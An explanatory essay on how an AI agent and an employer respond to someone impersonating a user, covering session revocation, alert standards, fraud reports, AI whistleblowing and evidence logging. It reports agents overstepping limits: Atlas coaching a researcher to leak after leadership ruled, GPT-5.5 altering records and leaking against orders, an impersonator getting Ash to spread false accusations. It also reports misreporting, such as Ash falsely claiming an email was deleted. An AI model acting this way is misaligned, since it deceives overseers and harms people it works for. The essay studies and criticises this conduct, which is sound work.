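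Stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations, so the security team has to do both. Suppose that before the analyst locked the account, the impostor had told Dana's agent to export her supplier list. The export might continue under the agent's own credentials, so the analyst has to stop it and revoke any access token the agent has already passed to another service. OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest affected authority and then verifying that downstream work has stopped. The team may therefore need to suspend part of the agent that raised the alert.

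OpenAI also recommends deciding in advance who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what must happen before it resumes. Companies should rehearse this before they give agents broad autonomy. Dana's employer could run a simple rehearsal by sending the agent a fake request and timing how long it takes somebody to end the right session.

### Sending the alert to other software

The payment system and the file store need a more structured alert than the written one an analyst can read. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework provides a standard way to send it. The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry body for login standards, approved the final version in September 2025, along with two specifications that define particular kinds of event.

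*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "transmitter" that sends short structured messages to one or more "receivers". Each message identifies its sender, the account or device it concerns and the event. The sender can sign the message so that the receiver can detect a forgery.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events that Dana's employer would need most. A "risk level change" event gives an account's new risk as low, medium or high, preferably with a reason. A "session revoked" event means a session has already ended. A "credential change" event reports a new, altered or deleted password or key, so it could have revealed the impostor's extra security key as soon as they added it.

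In Dana's case, the software around the agent could tell the company's login service that the account's risk level has changed from low to high. The login service would apply the company's rules, or wait for the analyst, and end Dana's sessions. It would then send "session revoked" events to the payment system and the file store, which would close their own sessions. The agent should not send a "session revoked" event itself, because it cannot end the session and the event would be false.

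The framework lets each company decide how its systems react, from making a note to enforcing a change automatically, so the same "high" rating could produce a log entry at one company and a lockout at another. The rating also leaves out much of what the agent knows, including how likely a takeover is. One agent might use "high" for a 20% probability and another for 95%. A transmitter can add a field for the probability, but a receiver that doesn't support the field will ignore it.

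Some smaller features are useful against impostors:

- Messages about the same underlying event can share an identifier, so a receiver needn't mistake three reports of one login for three pieces of evidence.
- An event can carry one explanation for administrators and another for the user. The user's version should be vague if the impostor might be reading Dana's screen.
- A receiver can ask for a test message to find out whether a quiet connection still works.
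- A transmitter can keep sending events about an account for a while after someone removes it from the list, in case an attacker removed it to avoid detection.

Standards for connecting agents to these signals are still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes practices for the whole field. The group that wrote it includes people from OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. According to a summary by API Evangelist, the draft allows participating software to subscribe to Shared Signals and requires it to stop using stored tokens once it detects that they have been revoked. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted the draft and had replaced it with a new one by September 2026.

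### Should the agent warn everyone else?

If an impostor is writing to Dana's colleagues, her agent could warn them all directly. Two cases in *Agents of Chaos* show why this can help and why it is dangerous.

Doug warned Mira that a researcher had begun with an ordinary conversation about research, asked for a list of files, and then asked the agent to move one. Mira compared this with her own messages and concluded that a genuine research contact may have no authority to give system instructions. Shapira and colleagues had not told the agents to share warnings.

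That result inspired the test mentioned earlier, in which a researcher posing as Ash's owner got Ash to email a false accusation to all its contacts. Within minutes, participants asked the researcher about the message, and some complained of spam. The accusation stayed off Moltbook only because of an unrelated suspension.

Doug warned one recipient, who could check the warning against what she had seen, whereas Ash relied on someone whose identity it had not verified and sent an accusation to people who could not check it. The number of recipients also matters, because a false warning is easier to correct with one colleague than with a thousand.

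Dana's agent should therefore send its evidence to the security team and let the team decide whom else to warn. The team can check the login records and find out who has received similar requests. A warning to those people can describe the behaviour without naming a suspect, for example: "Someone is using Dana's account to request payments to a new supplier. Please phone her before acting on any such request." The agent should never send a broad warning just because a message in Dana's name tells it to, since an impostor could have sent that message to spread panic or damage somebody's reputation.

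This arrangement is slower than a direct warning. If the agent can see that a colleague is about to pay the impostor, a short note asking them to wait could save the money. Dana's employer could authorise that one message in advance, with fixed wording and only for people the agent knows the impostor has contacted.

### When Dana and her employer disagree

If someone has taken over Dana's account, she shouldn't be able to veto an alert to the security team. She may not want the team involved, because it might see private mail or learn that she gave her assistant her password. But her employer set up the agent, owns the account, and has its own money and other staff to protect.

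Dana should still keep most of her privacy when the agent alerts the security team. The team needs the suspicious request, the login details and a record of what the agent did about them, but not unrelated messages such as Dana's conversation with a doctor that morning. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping the references and decision details that reviewers need while minimising private content, and the same limit makes sense for alerts. An analyst who wants to read more of the mailbox should ask Dana or get approval from someone with authority over such searches. Nelson and colleagues include legal experts in incident response partly to protect the right to privacy, and want only authorised staff to see incident records.

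It is harder to decide whether the agent should report a shared password. Suppose Dana confirms by phone that her assistant used her account with her permission. The agent then has no impersonation to report. However, the definition of an incident that NIST uses also covers violations of security policy, and sharing a password may be one. An employer could reasonably want to know, because shared passwords make real takeovers harder to spot. But if Dana expects her agent to report her, she has a reason to lie when it phones, and the phone call is the best evidence the agent gets.

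The agent would do better to treat the matter as closed, unless Dana's employer explicitly requires it to report shared passwords and has told staff about this rule. Dana could then make her choice knowing about the rule. If an authorised person asks what happened, the agent should answer truthfully. The employer can also remove most of the problem by giving the assistant his own account with limited rights.

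### When the suspect works in security

Security staff and IT administrators can often reset passwords and read logs, so a dishonest employee in either role could take over Dana's account and then close the alert about it. Nelson and colleagues warn of a similar risk with outside security providers, whose staff may have privileged access to a company's systems and data.

The agent needs a second contact outside the security team, such as the head of internal audit or a named company lawyer, to alert if the evidence points to someone who can read the team's alerts. For example, an administrator may have reset the principal's password two minutes before the suspicious request. The second contact must be able to bring in an investigator who doesn't report to the suspect. Human resources may become involved later, once somebody has established that an employee was responsible.

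An impostor could also abuse this route by writing "the security team is compromised, report only to me", much like the email that asked Doug and Mira to ignore the "fake Andy". The agent should switch recipients only if records the requester couldn't have written support it, and only to a person the employer chose beforehand. If the evidence is unclear, the agent can alert both the second recipient and the most senior person in security, provided neither is a suspect, but it shouldn't send the alert to a shared inbox.

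### People without a security team

If Dana used an agent at home, nobody would be waiting for its alert. Several companies could still do parts of the job:

| Task | Who can do it for a private person |
|---|---|
| End sessions and revoke access | The account holder, or the email provider if she can't log in |
| Stop a payment or freeze a card | The bank |
| Recover a hijacked phone number | The phone company |
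| See whether others are targets | The email provider and the bank |
| Judge an unclear case | The account holder, perhaps with a trusted contact |

Providers can sometimes spot an attack before any one customer does, because they can connect events across many accounts. Nelson and colleagues make this point about companies' service providers, but it applies equally to a consumer email service. The third OpenID specification, Risk Information Sharing and Coordination, lets services tell each other about changes to an account's security. For example, an email provider could tell a shop that it has disabled a hijacked address, and the shop could stop sending password resets there. The framework requires the provider to get the user's consent before sharing information she hasn't already agreed to release.

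The home agent should mainly help its principal contact these companies quickly. It can phone her, list the suspicious events in order, and remind her to call the number on the back of her bank card. It shouldn't ring the bank and claim to be her, because it would then be impersonating her too. If she wants the agent to freeze a card when she can't be reached, she should arrange that with the bank in advance and give the agent access to that one function.

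## Should an agent ever contact the authorities?

Suppose Dana's agent believes the $48,000 request and pays it, and she finds out an hour later. Her bank and the FBI may still be able to freeze the money, but only if somebody tells them. A rule that barred the agent from taking part in any report to the authorities could therefore cost her a lot.

An agent can help report an impersonator in three ways. It can decide by itself to contact the police. It can prepare a report for Dana to check and send. Or it can send a report under a standing instruction, such as a rule from her employer to file a complaint with the FBI whenever Dana denies a payment that has already gone out. The debate about AI "whistleblowing" is almost entirely about the first kind of reporting. A report that the agent prepares and Dana sends usually works just as well for recovering a stolen transfer.

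### Recovering a stolen transfer

IC3, the FBI's complaint center, has a team that tries to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it out of reach. If a complaint meets the team's criteria, it contacts the bank that received the transfer and asks it to freeze the account. If the money has already gone to another account and the team has the details, it can ask the next bank too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* give these results for 2025, with the foreign losses worked out by subtraction:

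| Transfers | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| To other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

A freeze doesn't guarantee that the victim gets the money back. The 3,900 incidents are a small, selected part of the million complaints that IC3 received that year, so a typical victim may do worse. The FBI doesn't break down the results by how quickly victims complained, so we can't tell from them how much money an hour's delay loses. But a freeze works only while the money is still in an account, and the FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence".

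In one case from August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys. The buyers told their bank, and their real attorneys tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to IC3, its team asked the receiving bank to freeze the money, and the bank replied that the full amount was still there and on hold.

Dana should first call her bank and ask it to recall the transfer. The FBI also advises victims to request a "hold harmless letter" or a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns money it should have kept. She should then file a complaint with the full transaction details on IC3's website, whatever the amount.

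The agent can prepare most of this in seconds. It can copy the amount, time, reference number and both banks' account details from the payment system, attach the false request, and give Dana the number of her bank's fraud desk. This helps most after an account takeover, which the FBI says can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. Dana would need a long time to list those by hand.

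If she can check the draft within five minutes, the agent gains little by sending it without her. Her employer may still want a standing instruction for nights and weekends. That instruction could let the agent alert the bank and file the complaint once the payment has left and someone with authority over it has said through a separate channel that they did not approve it. The agent should identify itself as software acting for the company and report the receiving account without accusing its owner.

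A report is most useful when the money has already been sent. The earlier 80% threshold for a police report was based on the report saving only $5,000. If a fast complaint saved 61% of $48,000, or about $29,000, the threshold would fall to about 41%. The 61% figure is optimistic because it is the share that banks froze in selected cases. If the agent has held back the payment, there is nothing to recover, and the case for a quick report is much weaker.

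Reporting can still protect other people. In March 2025, a Missouri victim complained about a $1.3 million transfer, and the receiving bank froze the account. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it. Dana therefore has a reason to report the account ending 4417 even if she lost nothing.

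### The case against reporting on its own initiative

The Missouri case also shows how easily an agent could accuse the wrong person. The owner of the receiving account turned out to be the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. An agent that saw only the false request and the account number would have had good reason to suspect the owner.

The agent's evidence about the requester is often weak too. Even after Dana denies a flagged request, about one report in ten would be wrong. An investigator can question her assistant or get records from the receiving bank, but the agent can see only the information its tools can access.

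A report also gives Dana's private information to outsiders, and she can't undo that. She might have good reasons not to involve the police. Perhaps the impostor is her brother, and she would rather get the money back from him quietly. If the agent reported him without asking her, it would be making that decision for her.

It's unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistaken report. The police can question a person who makes a false report, and courts can punish one who lied on purpose, but an agent can't pay damages or go to prison. Its developer, its deployer and Dana could each argue that they never told it to contact anyone.

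If agents reported crimes by themselves, attackers could exploit that too, just as an impostor got Ash to spread a false accusation. For example, someone could plant fake invoices in Dana's mailbox to get her assistant investigated. The same trick might work on every agent that runs on the same model.

Mistaken reports would also add up. IC3 receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. If a million agents each filed one mistaken complaint a year, that would add about 2,700 a day, and real victims would have to wait while staff sorted through them.

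### OpenAI's rule for its models and its own practice

OpenAI forbids its models to report wrongdoing on their own initiative. Under the *Model Spec*, an assistant may pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it. It must not adopt the goal of "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. Developers and users can't override this rule because it is set at the root level.

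The rule doesn't seem to prevent the other two kinds of report. If Dana asks her agent to draft a complaint, or her employer has told it when to file one, the agent is carrying out an instruction. But a developer probably couldn't get around the rule with a vague instruction such as "uphold the law", because the agent would then be choosing for itself what to enforce.

OpenAI does sometimes report its own users. According to a note beside the rule, the company automatically monitors for violations of its usage policies. After human review, OpenAI may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A person reviews the case because automated systems may detect a warning sign without fully capturing the user's intent, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

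Reports about child abuse are much more common than this might suggest. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit, between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The center reviews them and sends them to the police, as OpenAI explains in an earlier report.

A company can report users while forbidding its models to do so without being inconsistent, because its staff can compare a conversation with others, correct a mistake and answer to a court. OpenAI can still read and pass on conversations that its model must not disclose, so the arrangement protects users from a model's misjudgement more than it protects their privacy.

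### Who has a legal duty to report?

Most fraud victims have no general duty to report the crime, but some organisations do have reporting duties. US banks must file the suspicious activity reports described earlier, and US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. Organisations that lose control of personal data often have to notify a regulator, the people affected or both. If the impostor read customer records in Dana's mailbox, her employer may have such a duty even though no money moved.

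These duties fall on organisations because a regulator can question an organisation, fine it and order it to improve. A fine would have no effect on software. The organisation also chooses the software, decides who reads its alerts and employs people who can judge legal questions, such as whether a breach is serious enough to report. If the duties fell on software, a company might escape blame by pointing to an agent that had failed to file a report.

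The agent's job is to get the facts to the right person quickly. Deadlines for reporting a breach are often counted from when the organisation discovers it, so an unread alert could become a legal problem. Dana's employer should decide in advance which lawyer or compliance officer receives these alerts.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes that providers of online services also be required to report clear threats to the police, while an independent body of experts reviews difficult cases. Some borderline decisions would then move from the companies to the experts, but people would still be responsible for them.

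### The case for machines that report

Some researchers think AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, start from the idea that nobody can write rules for every situation, so an agent that can never break a rule will sometimes do harm by following one. Human societies already accept whistleblowing as a useful kind of rule-breaking, in which someone breaks a promise of secrecy so that an outside body can investigate serious wrongdoing.

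The paper also argues that machines could help users who know far less than the companies whose products they use. One example is software that asks website visitors for consent to data collection. Researchers have found that some sites collect the data without consent. A reporting function in that software could first inform the company, then an auditor if nothing changed, and eventually the users and regulators.

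Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the people who make, deploy or direct them. But they reject what they call "random snitching", including improvised emails to the authorities. Their agent would have to use an approved channel and follow a fixed order, from internal compliance staff to an independent auditor and then a regulator. It could skip the internal step in urgent cases, and the matter could move up if the internal staff failed to act within set limits.

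Somebody would also have to check each report. The proposed system would protect a report only if it makes a serious allegation, is coherent and doesn't contradict reliable evidence. It would hide the reporter's identity from everyone except designated investigators, and would penalise other leaks of secret information as violations.

This approach is closer to a standing instruction than the word "whistleblowing" suggests, because people decide beforehand whom the agent may tell and how. But it goes further than OpenAI's in giving agents a duty to act against their own makers. It also leaves open who would be liable for a wrongful report, which Slavkovik and colleagues say the law must settle.

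The paper's formal system covers only wrongdoing by the company that produces the agent. The paper treats reports about a user as possible exceptions to confidentiality, like those that apply to doctors. It discusses a smart speaker that picks up talk of a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy in the home and want governments to decide what such devices may report.

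Their best argument for whistleblowing is that a guilty organisation will suppress the evidence unless someone reports it externally. Dana has no such motive when an outsider impersonates her. She will usually want the impostor caught, so the agent can tell her and let her decide whether to contact the authorities.

### How models behave in tests

*SnitchBench* (2025), a test by the developer Theo Browne, measures how often models report an employer's wrongdoing. According to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*, the model works at Veridian Healthcare, a fictional company that is falsifying the results of a drug trial. It receives a tool, such as email or a command line, and four internal documents, each more incriminating than the last, from altered data to patient deaths.

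In the forum post *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?*, Martelletti reports that Claude 4 Opus contacted the authorities in 90% of runs and Grok 4 in 100%. Grok 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs. Martelletti calls the prompt neutral but also describes models being told to act "in the interest of public welfare", which could easily encourage them to report. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models behave.

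The scoring also leaves out the responses that matter most for Dana. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the grading model's instructions, under which only attempts to contact government agencies or the media count. They exclude emails to a company's own compliance staff and warnings to the user, so a model that warned Dana would get the same score as one that did nothing.

In July 2026, Anthropic published newer results in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team as an assistant called Atlas. Its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard". Another AI model played all the human colleagues and was told never to suggest leaking anything.

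Atlas learned that the company was about to announce that a new model resisted an attack using 150 "shots", or examples packed into the prompt. In an older test, the model had failed at 15. Atlas refused to help hide the older files and raised the problem with the head of evaluations, the team leader and finally the company's leadership. The leadership replied that it had seen the files and was confident in the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) found from the transcripts that this reply came from a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

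Atlas accepted the decision at first. Then the company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned and the older files disappeared. Atlas tried to email an external audit team, but the system blocked it. It then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, and listed ways a person could get it out. Atlas told her about the risks to her career and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice it. But it kept sending her reasons to act and drafted a harmless-looking question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

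The concern was legitimate, and Lynch and colleagues consider the internal complaints reasonable. They object to what Atlas did after the leadership decided. Blocking Atlas's email did not stop it from influencing what left the company, because it could still work through a person. Dana's employer should consider this before relying on blocked email alone.

The team then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and counted runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three runs. Six models did so once, and the other six, including Opus 4.5, never did. The total is nine of 260 runs, or about 3.5%. With only 20 runs per model, zero leaks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The count excludes leaks by a person whom the model had coached, as Atlas coached Jenny.

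In a different scenario, models had access to the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records to help him in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one other run, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and warned investors not to rely on his figures, although he had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues think it should only have refused to help Marcus any further, because a leak is irreversible and the model might be wrong about him.

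These scenarios show that some models will contact outsiders without permission. They don't give reliable rates for ordinary use, because the researchers searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome.

### Why an impostor is a different problem

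In all of these tests, the suspect is the agent's own employer or user, so reporting them means working against the principal. When an outsider impersonates Dana, she and the agent are usually on the same side, and she may want the impostor reported. A model that rarely reports its employer might report a stranger much more readily, so a low score in the July simulation is weak evidence of how the model would respond to impersonation.

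The wrongdoing in the tests is also real within the story. The drug trial is false and Marcus did take the money, so a report never names an innocent person. Dana's agent would first have to decide whether the evidence was genuine.

An account takeover can look like wrongdoing by the user. Suppose an impostor uses Dana's account to tell the agent to delete the record of a transfer. To the agent, Dana now looks much as Marcus did. Reporting her would give the police evidence against the victim, and obeying would destroy the evidence that could clear her. The agent should refuse to delete the record and contact Dana through a separate channel. If she is the one committing fraud, the agent can still decline to help her.

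### When someone's life is in danger

The hardest case is a threat to someone's life when the agent can't reach its principal. Suppose the agent refuses a payment, and the impostor stops pretending to be Dana and threatens to kill her tonight unless she pays. The message includes a photo of her front door. Neither Dana nor Omar answers the phone.

The agent should try everyone else it is allowed to contact, starting with the security desk at Dana's employer if someone is on duty. A person there can call the police, answer their questions and perhaps find out that Dana is at the theatre with her phone switched off. The agent should also refuse to tell the requester where she is.

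If nobody answers, OpenAI's rule on scope still applies, with no exception for emergencies. The agent needs authority to make an emergency call, even if one could argue that the call is a request for rescue, not law enforcement. An agent that follows these rules might therefore do nothing more while someone kills Dana, which is very hard to defend.

But an exception could also get someone killed. In "swatting", attackers report a fake emergency to get armed police sent to a victim's home. If threatening messages reliably made agents call the police, an attacker could swat someone without speaking to an emergency operator.

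The threshold for an emergency call should still be far below the one for a crime report, because the agent can ask the police to check that Dana is safe without accusing anyone. Calling when there is a 1% chance that the threat is real would mean treating one missed emergency as being as bad as 99 needless visits. If only one such threat in 1,000 is real, the wording alone would not meet that threshold, but a photo of her door taken the same day might.

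Human reviewers find these decisions difficult too. In February 2026, police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had detected and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page from the law firm Edelson.

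In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that it had since loosened its criteria, so it can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Lower thresholds can also cause harm, and Edelson quotes the company's earlier warning that unannounced police visits could cause a young person "distress".

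The case is a warning against assuming that human review will catch every danger. It doesn't show that a model would have judged better, and an agent in Dana's mailbox would have no experts to consult. The better solution is for her employer to make a narrow exception to its ban on outside reports:

If the agent finds a specific threat to someone's life, it immediately tries every contact on its list, including the security desk. If nobody answers within five minutes and there is evidence beyond the wording of the threat, it calls the emergency number for the threatened person's location. It says that it is an automated system, reads out the threat, explains what it could not confirm and asks for a safety check. It says who sent the threat only if the emergency operator asks, and then gives only the account details. It keeps trying to reach someone on its list and tells the emergency operator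 at once if the threat turns out to be false.

Dana should agree to this clause before anyone switches it on, since the police would come to her door. The agent may run on a server in another country, so the deployer has to store her address and the emergency number that serves it. The deployer should test the connection with the emergency service's permission, because some services may not accept automated calls. If hers doesn't, the employer needs a staffed desk that can make the call.

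## What evidence should the agent keep?

Dana's bank and her employer's security team can act on an alert before anyone has proof, but someone later has to establish what happened, perhaps to prosecute the thief or to clear Dana's assistant. By then the impostor may have deleted the email, and some systems erase their login records after a few weeks. The software around the agent can save the evidence as soon as the request arrives.

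Suppose again that the $48,000 request came from Dana's work account at 10:42, the agent held the payment, and Dana said by phone that she knew nothing about it. Investigators would need these records:

| Record | What it can show | Where the original is |
|---|---|---|
| The original email with its full headers | Whether it came from Dana's account, and by what route | Mail server |
| Account, device and session identifiers | Which login sent the request | Login service |
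| The agent's tool calls and their results | What the agent tried to do, and whether it worked | The software around the agent and each system it called |
| Phone calls and approvals | Who confirmed or denied the request, when, and on which number | Phone and payment systems |
| What changed | The hold, the block on new suppliers, any new forwarding rule or security key | Payment system, mail server, login service |
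| The agent's set-up at the time | Its model, instructions, memory and permissions | The deployer's records |

The headers are lines that mail programs normally hide. They list the servers that handled the message and the results of checks on the sender's domain. If an outsider forged Dana's address, the headers will usually show that the message came from outside the company. If someone took over her account, the headers will show that her company's server sent the message. Forwarding an email usually drops these lines, so the software should save the original message as a file.

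Every record also needs an exact time and time zone, because investigators have to put events from several systems in order. If the mail server's clock is four minutes fast, the request may seem to have arrived after a login that actually followed it.

This evidence is spread across several logs. According to OpenAI's enterprise guide, the gateway that controls access can show what an agent attempted, the machine's own records can show what state the machine was in, and the software that runs the agent can often help explain why the agent acted. The guide says investigators should be able to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one, which in Dana's case means telling a payment the agent prepared from one the bank sent.

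### Why a screenshot or a summary is not enough

A screenshot of a Discord message shows the name "Dana" but usually not the account ID. A screenshot of an email normally leaves out the headers. Anyone can also edit a screenshot, or change the text on the page before taking one. A screenshot can still show a colleague which message to look for.

The agent's own summary may leave things out. Shapira and colleagues describe a researcher asking the agent Jarvis to list every email from a 12-hour window. Jarvis listed six, then returned 18 when asked to cross-check. An investigator with only the first list would have missed two-thirds of the emails and had no way to notice.

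A summary may also misinterpret what happened. After Ash disabled its email client to protect a secret, it posted a long account online that presented the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". Another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a password, but the password was fictional, and the researcher who wanted it deleted had sent it to Ash.

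NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant information, because there are often several ways to search. Investigators need the original records so that someone else can search them for anything the first examiner missed.

### How to make a copy that others can trust

The software should copy the email before anyone moves or deletes it. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a best-practice document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, advises investigators to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. For Dana's agent, that is the current conversation. OpenClaw, for example, compresses long conversations after prompting the agent to save anything important, so the agent decides which details reach its memory files.

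Brezinski and Killalea also recommend a bit-level copy of a system's storage, which can include traces of deleted files. The security team might need one if it suspects that the impostor has tampered with the agent's machine, but for a single email the original file is enough. The guidelines favour testing the procedure for evidence collection beforehand and automating it where possible, for speed and accuracy. Software that copies every payment request on arrival saves the evidence before the impostor knows that anyone is suspicious.

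The agent should compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file it saves. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. If someone changes "$48,000" to "$43,000" in a saved email, the hash will be completely different. If an investigator recomputes the hash a year later and gets the same result, that is strong evidence that nobody has altered the copy since the first hash was computed. The hash can't show who wrote the email or whether the file was genuine to begin with.

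For a log with many entries, the software can link the hashes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + entry n)

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. Each hash depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so changing the fifth entry changes the fifth hash and every one after it. But an attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes or cut off the last few entries, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system.

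The software around the agent should save the copy in an evidence store where it can add files but not change or delete them. The agent and Dana's account should have no access to the store, because an impostor may control either one. The store should also have a different administrator from the mail system, in case the suspect works in IT.

The agent should keep a chain of custody, which lists everyone who has held the evidence, when they had it and what they did with it. For Dana's email, it might show that the mail software saved the file at 10:42, an analyst copied it at 11:20, and she sent a copy to the bank at 15:00. NIST's guidance on managing evidence includes an example form. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and colleagues, 2022) covers what happens after collection, including how preserving digital evidence differs from preserving other kinds. One difference is that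 a file can be copied perfectly, so Dana's employer can keep two copies in separate places and compare their hashes.

### What the software must log outside the agent

These methods assume that the system being investigated doesn't lie about its own actions or destroy its own records. Agents have done both.

When Ash disabled its email client, it announced "Email account RESET completed" and claimed that the secret was gone. But Ash had deleted only the email set-up on its own machine, and its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. A log of Ash's statements would therefore have contained false evidence that the email no longer existed.

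For Dana's payment, the log should therefore contain both the agent's claim that it held the payment and the payment system's response, such as a payment number and the status "on hold". The software should check the status again a minute later, in case the hold failed.

The second problem is that an agent can delete its own records. The impostor who posed as Ash's owner had Ash delete its memory files. OpenClaw's daily logs are supposed to be append-only, so the agent should add entries without changing old ones, but nothing enforces this. An agent with administrator rights could also alter or delete any other log on the same machine. Shapira and colleagues could still publish the full Discord conversations because they weren't in the files Ash deleted.

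The software should therefore send at least these records to a separate system as they arise:

- each incoming message in its original form, with the identifiers the platform supplies
- each tool call, including failed and blocked ones, with the response from the system that received it
- each approval, taken from the system where the person gave it
- each change to the agent's instructions, memory or permissions, with the earlier version
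- the full conversation, before any compression
- the text of any linked document the agent reads, because its owner can change it later

The agent can add notes about its reasons, but the log should label them as the agent's own account. If another company runs the agent, Dana's employer should find out in advance which of these records that company keeps and how quickly it can supply them.

### How the records enter a US court

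In a US federal court, whoever offers a record must first show that it is what they say it is. This usually required a live witness until December 2017, when Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence began allowing a written certification from a qualified person instead. State courts have their own rules.

Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if the system produces accurate results. The engineer who runs the payment system could certify its log of the hold. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and authenticated by "a process of digital identification", which usually means a hash. The analyst could certify that the saved email has the same hash as the original. Under both rules, the other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the record.

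A certification shows only that the record is authentic. An authentic email from Dana's account could still have come from a thief. The court may also exclude a record as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The agent's note that Dana "said she knew nothing about the request" could be excluded for this reason because it repeats her words, so she may need to testify herself.

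The agent's conclusions are more likely to be disputed than its logs. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries that AI output could reach a court through a Rule 902(13) certification, or a witness who merely "pressed the button", without anyone explaining whether it is reliable. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. That party would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A redraft from May 2026 would ordinarily also require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

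Dana's employer should store the agent's estimates, and the error rates behind them, separately from the raw records. The agent's statement that "about 90 in 100 requests that I flag and she denies are fake" probably contains expert opinion, while a record that an email arrived at 10:42 does not. If they are stored separately, the employer could offer the records in court without having to defend the estimate.

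Rule 707 is not law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments on it and declined in May 2026 to recommend action. In June, the Standing Committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

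A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fake evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a party who claims AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of this. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee's adviser has proposed a list of possible signs of fabrication, including missing metadata, no original file and gaps in the chain of custody. A screenshot of Dana's email could have all three problems. These disputes still seem rare. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, though the survey results don't include fakes that nobody challenged.

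### Private content and data-protection duties

Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for a Social Security number in an email, but handed over the whole email on request, including the number, bank details and medical information. A log that copies whole emails also collects private details that nobody asked for. OpenAI warns that storing prompts and other context can create privacy obligations.

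The software should save the suspicious email in full, but only the identifiers and times of unrelated messages the agent reads. It should also remove passwords and access tokens from the record of tool calls, since anyone who broke into the log could use them. If reviewers don't need some of the content, the security team can give them a redacted copy with its own hash and keep the original sealed. Redacting the only copy would change its hash and might remove evidence that helps the accused.

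Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. These limits protect Dana, her assistant and the owner of the supplier account. Her employer might delete the evidence after 30 days if Dana confirms the request, and otherwise keep it until any investigation or court case ends. Somebody must also be able to pause automatic deletion, because US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit it should have expected.

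### Keeping the impostor's text away from the agent

The saved email may contain instructions aimed at the agent. If the software puts that text in the agent's memory, the agent may read it later and obey it.

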